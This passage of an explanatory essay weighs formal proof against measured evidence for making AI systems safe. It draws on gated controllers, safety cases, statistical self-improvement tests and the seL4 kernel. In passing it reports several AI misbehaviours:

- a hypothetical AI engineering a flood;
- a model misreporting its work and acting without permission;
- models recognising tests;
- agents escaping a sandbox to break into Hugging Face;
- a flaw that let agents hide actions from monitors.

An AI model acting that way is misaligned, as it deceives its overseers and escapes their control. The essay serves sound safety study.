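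They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The lowest grade of world model is having none. Above that come trained simulators that nobody can read, then models that experts have audited, then models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The top grade needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the hunches of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to follow. Only the top three of the eleven verifier grades give a strong guarantee, and the weakest of those three is a finite run of tests with a formula for how much it leaves uncovered.

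People are difficult to represent in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds in every case.

### A water tank, from start to finish

Suppose a waterworks lets an opaque AI control the pump that fills a storage tank, because the AI is good at pumping when electricity is cheap. The specification is that the water level *h* always stays between 100 and 900 centimetres. The world model consists of four statements:

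- once a minute the controller sets a pumping rate *u*, between 0 and 30 centimetres of depth a minute, and the pump follows it;
- the town draws water at between 0 and 20 centimetres a minute, varying in any way it likes;
- the gauge reading *r* is within 5 centimetres of the true level;
- no other water enters or leaves.

A gate stands between the AI and the pump. It accepts the AI's choice of *u* only if

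*r* + 5 + *u* ≤ 900 and *r* − 5 + *u* − 20 ≥ 100.

The left-hand condition covers the case where the gauge reads low and the town draws nothing, and the right-hand condition covers the case where the gauge reads high and the town draws all it can. If either condition fails, a simple backup controller takes over for that minute. It stops the pump if the reading is above 500 and otherwise runs it at 30. For example, if the gauge reads 880 and the AI requests 25, the gate computes 880 + 5 + 25 = 910 and rejects the request, so the backup controller stops the pump.

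The proof uses the invariant that the level is within its limits at the start of each minute. The level starts within them. If the gate accepts *u*, the two conditions keep it there. If the backup stops the pump, the level cannot rise, and since it was at least 495, it cannot fall below 475. If the backup runs the pump at full rate, the level rises by at least 10, and since it was at most 505, it ends no higher than 535. The limits on the two rates apply at every moment, so the level also stays within its limits between readings.

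This proof doesn't refer to the AI, so the gate would do the same two sums for a network a thousand times larger or for one that had replaced itself. The model also doesn't forecast how much water the town will use. For a more complicated output, such as a new control program, the AI would have to supply the proof, and the gate would check it line by line.

### What the tank's guarantee rests on

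Each of the four statements can be false. The fire brigade may draw more than 20 centimetres a minute, or a power cut may stop the pump. If the gauge sticks at 600, the gate will allow full pumping indefinitely, and on a night when nobody uses water the tank will be above 900 in just over ten minutes.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong and switches to a backup if it finds them. It would catch the stuck gauge if the AI were pumping at 30. After two minutes the level must have risen by at least 20 centimetres, so the reading should have risen by at least 10. But at a pumping rate of 20, a working gauge would also give a steady reading if the town were using all the water. If the town is using none, the level rises from 600 to 900 in a quarter of an hour with no alarm. Switching to the backup would not help, because it relies on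 the same gauge. The waterworks needs a second gauge, or a float that cuts the pump's power at a fixed height.

An AI that wanted a flood could also make the assumptions fail. It could switch the pump between 0 and 30 every minute until a valve wore out and stuck open. The gate would approve every command while the level was near the middle of the tank. A real attack on memory chips, called Rowhammer, works in a similar way. A program keeps accessing memory it is allowed to use until bits flip in neighboring cells. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

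They also point out that such doubts compound with every step, just as small risks do over a long series of self-modifications. Suppose the chance that one of the tank's four statements fails is one in a million each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the flawless proof guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a year without trouble. At one in a billion, it guarantees 99.95 per cent. The waterworks would have to estimate those probabilities from records of gauges and pumps, because it cannot derive them by logic.

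The tank example also shows a gap in the argument that proof is the only path to safety. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may find it. If the tank's axioms did not include the statement that the town draws at most 20 centimetres a minute, nobody could prove that the tank never runs low, because a town that draws 50 would be consistent with the remaining axioms. But the real town might never draw more than 15. A missing proof is a good reason to worry because it means that the axioms allow a failure, but that failure may be impossible in the real world.

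### Whether anyone can describe the world well enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson set out the main practical objections to both proposals, and Omohundro answered him at length. Dickson's basic point is that proofs cover symbols, not the physical world. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain bugs would not make the landing software fail, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

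Omohundro replied that the world has some five million bridges and that collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers have equations and tables for designing bridges and know where these apply. A computer could store those design rules formally and check a proof that a new bridge follows them. A critic objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and look for cases the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He proposed proving safety against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries, but this depends on somebody describing that class correctly.

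Dickson next objects that nobody has complete rules for biology or society. He argues that to know whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a chatbot's answer might end up in a speech or an email to anyone in the world, and a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

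In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes the same complaint about DNA synthesisers. He maintains a widely used program for testing software and says he likes formal verification. But he thinks it would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology to build a synthesiser that must prove the DNA it makes is safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

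The more general of Omohundro's two answers is that a proof does not always need a simulation. The energy of an ideal weight on a spring never changes, so a physicist can calculate the farthest it will swing without following its motion. The tank proof doesn't use a simulation either. This is a good reply to the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for the effects of a virus.

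His other answer was to prove less. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved body, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot work without one. That seems achievable, and it avoids Hatfield-Dodds's criticism. But it is a much weaker guarantee than Tegmark and Omohundro had described a year earlier, when they wrote of design software that would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". The approved body would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, using what it knows about biology.

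Even with a complete set of rules, a prediction would need a starting state, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure it. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for error. How much must be known about the starting state varies greatly with the property being proved. The tank proof requires only that the level starts within the limits.

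Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could take over would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world that well, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is clever but proves too little. The AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan in advance. The AI's own world model might also be as unreadable as the rest of it.

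Proponents of this view add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. But an engineer who runs the real pump on the real tank for a month learns something about the fire brigade and the valves, even without thinking to include them in a model.

### Whether the proof belongs to the machine

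Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one described in the proof. A faulty transistor or a hidden back door would make the proof irrelevant, and finding either could require taking the machine apart. A user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical machines will need continual inspection, which AI companies may refuse.

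Tegmark and Omohundro rely on hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, after which it can no longer authenticate itself. This protects a machine after it leaves the factory, but the buyer still has to trust the factory. They admit that the erasure also gives vandals an easy way to disable machines.

A programmer in the same debate raised a problem that exists even with perfect hardware. An AI's program could exchange a series of ordinary messages with somebody else's database and happen to trigger an unknown fault. One can prove that a program behaves as its author intended, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of everything else, including undiscovered faults.

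In his replies, Omohundro narrowed the claim. He said he aimed to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, not to prove that a general AI always behaves well. When a critic suggested that a hostile AI might build its own facilities underground, beyond the reach of any provable contract, he called the issue potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the years before that infrastructure exists the most dangerous.

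### The charge that nobody would use it

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that explicit, verified software will not match machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If so, anyone who insists on such software will lose to competitors who don't. This objection seems fair against the expectation that deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks, but it is weaker against a gate. The tank's AI can be any network, and the waterworks loses only the actions the gate refuses, all of which occur when the water is near the top or bottom of the tank. A gate that had to approve medical advice, however, could easily refuse most of what made the AI worth having.

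On cost, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer could reuse a good specification and good verification tools for one AI after another, but has to pay for thorough testing again with each new system. The argument is strongest where the specification stays the same, as at the waterworks, which could keep its gate for decades.

Another proposal is to use AI only as a tool for writing verified software. Hatfield-Dodds calls this unstable because somebody will soon ask the tool which action a robot should take next and run that question in a loop, which turns the tool into an agent. A gate on the robot would check the agent's commands like any others, but this doesn't help with robots that have no gate.

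### What ARIA's programme changed

The largest practical attempt described here is the *Safeguarded AI* programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The programme had a budget of £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. It set out to build a common platform on which people could write world models and specifications and check proof certificates. A separate strand was to develop the AI that would do much of the work, and in April 2025 ARIA invited machine-learning organisations to apply.

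ARIA cancelled the main phase of that strand, for which it had planned £18 million, before the end of the year. In November, ARIA (2025) explained that it probably would not have selected any team. After watching the last four or five leading models, it expected many of the abilities it had meant to pay for to arrive soon without its help. It focused on the platform instead and widened the platform's scope beyond the control of physical machinery.

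In 2026 Nora Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. ARIA said the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and Ammann's revised thesis centres on an open-source toolkit for mathematical assurance. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

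Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with modelling the world, and that serious help with modelling might come only from a superintelligence, which would be too late. ARIA's change of plan fits the first, more optimistic part of that prediction. The new targets are also programs and chips, where people made the environment and can describe most of it exactly. ARIA did not give this as its reason, so the move is only weak evidence that world models were the obstacle.

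### Where the complexity goes

Hatfield-Dodds says that the three-part scheme has not solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", since somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. The tank example partly supports him, because its proof moved the difficulty from an AI that nobody understands to four statements about pumps and water. But that move is a large gain, since the statements don't modify themselves, a plumber can dispute them, and they will still apply to next year's AI. This answers the claims about complexity and self-modification for any property of this sort.

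Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why such a gain should be common. The rules of chess are far simpler than any program that plays it well, so it may be much easier to write a world model that people can read than to make a capable AI readable. That is plausible in many parts of engineering. Goertzel's worry about revisions to physics matters little here, because problems such as a stuck gauge or a stolen key will cause trouble much sooner.

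The comparison with chess fails where the property depends on what people will believe or do. Listing everything people might do was enough for the tank, because the worst the town could do was draw 20 centimetres a minute. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the list would include people who act on good advice in disastrous ways, so no useful answer would pass. The verifier would need a model that separates likely reactions from merely possible ones. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. If, as they remark, such a model would itself be an AGI, its builders would have to verify it too.

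## The view that measured evidence must stand in for proof

Where nobody can write an adequate world model, builders can still watch what a system does and argue from the results. Goertzel's 2010 plan to experiment on early systems took this approach. He wrote in his IEET essay that the results would help people decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought an AI would learn human values best by dealing with people, and he accepted that this offered no guarantees.

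Goertzel's plan works only if the early systems are safe to study. He thought a sudden leap in ability was very unlikely until some machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that level. He worried more about people misusing the early systems. He also considered the harm of delay, since advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day.

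Yampolskiy and Fox set a much harder standard. They wanted a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without intervention, and ideally each generation would produce a proof that outsiders could examine. They called AGI research unethical unless careful safety design came first, and they proposed review boards like those that vet medical experiments. But they too wanted experiments on limited systems. They disagree with Goertzel mostly about when experiments become too dangerous and whether findings about weak systems still hold for strong ones.

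By 2026 OpenAI was following something like Goertzel's plan. In August it held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs supplied "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity.

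### How a safety case is put together

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

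The writers begin with one claim about one setting, such as "this coding agent will not permanently destroy our customers' records during its six weeks of use". They divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each. They also state their assumptions and the ways the argument could fail. A proof can serve as evidence, but so can a test, a record of past use or an expert's judgement. The case for the coding agent might rest on three claims:

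- the agent tries to delete records it should keep in at most one task in 10,000, because it never did so in 30,000 trials;
- a monitor stops 99 per cent of such attempts, because it caught 990 of the 1,000 that staff planted;
- staff can restore 99 per cent of deleted records, because they have practised doing so from backups.

If these safeguards fail independently, the agent causes a permanent loss in about one in 100 million tasks, and the risk of at least one such loss over a million tasks is about 1 per cent. But suppose that in one attempt out of a hundred, the agent also finds a way to disable both the monitor and the backups. Staff who tested each safeguard separately would not notice this, but the rate of permanent loss would rise to about one in a million tasks, and the risk over a million tasks would exceed 60 per cent.

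Such shared weaknesses do occur. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

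A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who compiled it had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. A good safety case therefore needs a reviewer who actively looks for flaws in it.

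### A billion hours

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained in 1993 that testing alone can establish little about life-critical software. The usual target for an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of surviving *t* hours of testing is e^(−λ*t*). Showing a rate of one in a billion hours therefore takes about a billion hours without a failure, or 114,000 years. Even then the evidence is weak, because a system that only just misses the target would pass this test about 37 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need three billion hours.

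Having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote avoids this only if the versions can be shown to fail independently. If they do, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would rarely fail together. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing independence at the required level would take about as long as testing the whole system. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of an AI company's safeguards faces the same difficulty.

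AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can copy the system and test the copies in parallel. A million copies would complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. This helps only if the tests resemble real use. Engineers know fairly well what a flight computer's sensors will report, because physics limits the possible readings. An AI agent deals with websites that change and with people who are looking for its weaknesses. If one user finds a sentence that makes it misbehave and posts it online, the failure rate can rise overnight from almost zero to a high level. Earlier testing, however long, would have missed this failure unless it included that sentence.

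### Evidence about a system that will soon be gone

Developers may also replace a model before they have learned much about it. Suppose people give a model a million tasks a day for six weeks, after which a successor takes over. If a particular kind of harm never occurs in those 42 million tasks, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below one in 14 million. This is excellent evidence if the harm is a lost invoice, but much too weak if it is a disaster that could kill thousands of people. The developers also don't have the full six weeks of evidence until they are about to replace the model.

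The developers could apply the predecessor's record to its successor if they had good reason to think the two would behave alike. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests caution. OpenAI scrapped the model's planned release less than a month after releasing its predecessor, the flagship GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the newer model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

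OpenAI found these problems in internal tests before the public had the model, which is how Goertzel's method should work. Tests can justify stopping more easily than continuing, because a few clear failures may be enough to stop, while continuing requires a long run of successes under realistic conditions.

### An error budget for self-improvement

Even if every replacement needs fresh evidence, the builders can still limit the chance that any replacement in a long series was a mistake. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead of the Gödel machine's proof. The machine adopts a change only if new trials give strong enough evidence that the changed version scores higher than the current one.

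The builders choose a total error budget, say 5 per cent, and divide it among the tests. The *k*th test may accept a change that is no improvement with a probability of at most 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) and nearly all the terms cancel in the sum. The machine can therefore keep testing changes indefinitely, and the chance that it ever adopts one that fails to improve its score stays below 5 per cent. This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals. Each test uses up its share of the budget even if it rejects the change.

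One form of the test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a pound and stakes a fixed fraction of their money on each trial, winning if the new version beats the old one. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The first test can therefore accept the change once the gambler has £40, while the tenth requires £2,200.

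In the first experiment, a program that estimates areas under curves could change how finely it divided each curve. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run. A gate that used only eight comparisons accepted at least one change that did not improve the program in 76.5 per cent of runs. The statistical gate never accepted such a change, and the program ended up solving 77.7 per cent of its problems instead of 75.8 per cent. This gate needed about nine times as many trials. But an ordinary 5 per cent test of each change, with no shared budget, also made no errors and needed fewer trials.

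The drawback of caution was clearer in simulated data. The budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that made no difference, and hardly any involved harmful ones. When even the largest available improvements were small, the machine accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run with the budget, compared with 1.3 with the ordinary test.

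In the last experiment, the first proposed change to an image-recognition neural network was to continue training it at a lower learning rate. In 25,000 random comparisons, only the new version was right 3,941 times and only the old version was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the change. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The next candidate had scored 0.4 percentage points higher during development, but in fresh comparisons only the candidate was right 401 times and only the existing version was right 405 times, so the gate rejected it. The gate worked as designed in this example, but two decisions are little evidence of how it would perform over thousands. In a September 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues reclassified their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory.

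The guarantee covers a score, which the builders have to choose well. A score can rise at every update while true performance falls, as Moser and colleagues showed for time limits. The guarantee also assumes, as with the bank's gate, that the machine cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of spending.

They credit a related warning to Jean Feng and colleagues (2021), who studied medical software and examined rules that approve an update if it is not much worse than the current version. If each update may lower accuracy by one percentage point, 20 approved updates could lower it by 20 points. Requiring a real improvement each time avoids this decline but also rejects many harmless changes.

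A budget that must last forever becomes very tight. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, their kind of gate will accept only a finite number of changes. The proof doesn't establish when the improvements will stop, and its upper limit on their number is far too large to be useful in practice.

### Eighty-seven improvements in a million

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how severe such a limit could be. The main inequality is standard, as Scrivens acknowledges, but its application to a gate that sorts a long series of changes into safe and unsafe is new.

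The gate scores each proposed change on some measured features and accepts it if the score is high enough. Safe changes score higher on average than unsafe ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. Suppose each set follows a bell curve and the averages are one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1.

Suppose the system will propose a million changes, and its owners allow a total risk of 1, meaning that if all the changes were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average. This limit is not especially strict, since the chance of accepting at least one would be about 63 per cent, by the earlier calculation for compounding risks. Each unsafe change may then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of acceptance, so the owners have to set the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average score of the unsafe changes. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average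 of the safe ones, so even if all million proposals were safe, the gate would accept only about 87.

Running the system for longer helps little. With the same total risk, the best possible gate of this kind accepts about 33 of 10,000 safe changes and 87 of a million, so a hundred times as many proposals yield fewer than three times as many improvements. Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier that accepts half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones, which would accept 500,000 of the million. That acceptance rate is an assumption, so the comparison shows how much such a verifier would help if someone could build one.

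The figure of 87 also depends heavily on the separation. If the gate could take several independent readings of each change and average them, the separation would grow with the square root of the number of readings:

| Independent readings per change | Separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | about 2,900 |
| 9 | 3 | about 40,000 |
| 16 | 4 | about 226,000 |
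| 25 | 5 | about 597,000 |

With 25 such readings, the classifier does better than the verifier in the example. This is consistent with the theorem, which takes the gate's measurements as fixed. But a developer can also improve the measurements, which weakens Scrivens's conclusion that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification.

The difficulty is again independence, because twenty-five tests that share a blind spot may amount to one test. The separation could also start much lower than 1. Scrivens reports values between 0.06 and 0.09 for three physical control systems. At 0.09, the gate would accept one or two safe changes in a million, and reaching a separation of 5 would take about 3,000 independent readings of each change.

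### What the verifier has to know

The proposed verifier avoids overlapping scores because it starts with much more information. For a drone, that information might be that the present controller keeps it at least two metres from every obstacle on a list of routes, and that each unit of change in the controller's settings shifts the flight path by at most four metres. A change of less than half a unit then cannot cause a collision on those routes, so the verifier only has to measure each change and accept it if it is below half a unit.

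This works only if somebody has already shown that the original controller is safe in every listed situation, measured its margin of safety, and found a reliable upper limit on the effect of any change. A classifier with the same knowledge could apply the same rule. The advantage comes from knowing a region where every change is safe, and for most properties of a large AI, nobody knows such a region.

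The region may also be tiny. According to Scrivens's formula for language models, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would leave it after three or four ordinary training steps, and a network with the dimensions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-7B would leave it after two. The verifier could accept any number of small adjustments within the region, but somebody would have to verify a new starting point before the model could move beyond it.

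Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2 by changing 147,456 numbers in a small add-on to the network. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The starting perplexity was about 16, which means the model was as uncertain of the next word or word-part as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. All 50 random changes inside the region passed, and so did 92 of the 100 outside it.

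Fifty passes show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent. Scrivens estimated the limit on the effect of a change by trying random changes and multiplying the result by five. That estimate would have permitted a region almost 40 times as wide, but Scrivens capped it, so the experiment did not test the boundary that the formula gave. The test shows that the gate can run on a language model, but it did not measure anything that most people would call safety, since a model could keep its perplexity low while giving fluent instructions for making a poison.

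### What measurement has predicted well

A great merit of perplexity is that developers can predict it, while nobody can make comparable predictions about a worm's behaviour. Perplexity rises and falls with a model's average loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the text that actually comes next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over a very wide range, ten times as much computing power reduced the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described how the company accurately forecast that model's final loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

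So some things about a large network can be predicted, and critics who say otherwise are wrong. But being able to predict an average doesn't mean being able to predict rare events. If a model started to lie in one answer out of 100,000, its average loss would hardly change. The GPT-4 report also mentioned a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Even so, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, together with other evaluations, to define thresholds for AI models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this in late 2026 as part of a call for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to cross a threshold, its company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

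OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published.

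METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is closer to practical ability. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For several years the trend was regular enough for forecasters to extend it. In May 2026, however, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had just reached at least that level. The measure had become least reliable for the most capable systems, whose safety cases would need to rely on it most. Time horizons also don't indicate how a model will choose to use its abilities.

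### What the tests missed

Testing becomes harder still if the system can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that can do this could behave well in every test and differently afterwards, although the study did not show that any model did so. Running millions more tests would not help, because the model could recognise all of them. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

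Some failures also appear only under conditions that the testers did not think to create. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model built for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access. It found, for example, that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained the model to remember them better, built new tests from the real incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action alone. OpenAI reported that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

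This is Goertzel's cycle of building, studying and correcting, and it seems to have worked. But OpenAI could write those tests only because the failures had happened where people could notice them and recover. After a catastrophe, there might be no chance to recover. Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

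OpenAI has since put less trust in any single kind of evidence. After a configuration error in September gave another model limited internet access, the company paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's intentions, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

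That order of priorities fits the evidence. Engineers can state exactly what a barrier against internet access should prevent, and attackers can test it thousands of times. A model's honesty is much harder to define, and the model may detect when someone is testing it. But a barrier that has withstood every attack so far may have a flaw that a more capable successor model finds.

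## How far the verification of large software reaches and what it costs

Engineers have gone beyond testing a few programs and proved that they are free of whole classes of flaw. The best known of these programs is seL4, the kernel that CSER cited against the argument from Rice's theorem. Its developers recorded how much work the proof took and have published the faults found afterwards, so seL4 gives unusually firm evidence of what verifying complex software involves.

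### The seL4 kernel

A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a fault in any line can do unlimited damage. The Linux kernel includes file systems, network code and thousands of device drivers. A microkernel such as seL4 leaves these to ordinary programs, which the hardware isolates from one another, and keeps only a few mechanisms, such as passing messages and controlling which program may use which memory. When its developers finished the first proof in July 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that created it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long.

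The central result is functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they proved it in two steps. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should achieve. A more detailed design, which they first wrote as a working prototype in Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code adds the remaining detail. At each step, they proved that the more detailed version does only what the less detailed one permits. For example, the abstract specification originally let the kernel run any program that was ready, while the C code always picks a particular one, so they had to prove that the one it picks is always ready.

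Most of the work went into invariants, which are conditions, such as "every pointer leads to an object of the expected type", that must still hold after every request. Showing that they do took 80 per cent of the effort in the first step.

The team also proved that the specification enforces security. Integrity means that no program can change data without permission, and proving it took only 7.4 person-months. The C code can do only what the specification allows, so the result also holds for the code with no extra work. Confidentiality, which means that no program can obtain another's data without permission, is harder to extend to the code. A specification that lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs also permits a kernel that uses a secret to choose between them, which reveals the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and repair the earlier proofs,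 and confidentiality took 40.7 person-months in all.

A separate tool later compared the compiled machine code with the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took 20.5, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The later proofs that Klein and colleagues list bring the total to about 29 person-years, or 13 times the effort of writing the kernel. That ratio is somewhat misleading, because the team wrote the kernel with unusually little effort. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering. They also found that seL4 with its correctness proof cost $362 a line, compared with around $1,000 a line, by an industry rule of thumb, for high-security software certified the conventional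 way. The team estimated in 2014 that anyone repeating the exercise could write and verify a new kernel in eight person-years.

Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to Intel processors had exposed before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or missing checks, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code compared the signal with zero.

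### Where the seL4 proof stops

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. People have found defects in every kind of code the proof doesn't cover. The verified and unverified parts come from the same project, so the comparison is fairly good, although verified code also gets more careful attention.

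The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a complete list of the proofs' assumptions. On Arm processors, the proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of kernel startup code. They also assume that the hardware follows its specification, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its model of the machine, which leaves out how long operations take.

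One of these assumptions, that cache operations are harmless, turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix in July for a flaw that could crash verified versions on older Arm processors. A program with certain permissions could have the kernel run a cache operation on a page of memory that was no longer in use. The kernel did not check whether the page was in use, so the processor raised an error and the whole system stopped. Every earlier version had this flaw. The proof was still valid, but because it relied on the false assumption, it did not rule out the crash.

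The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified Intel version, which let a malicious virtual machine and its manager together run any code inside the kernel. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code outside the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in that release.

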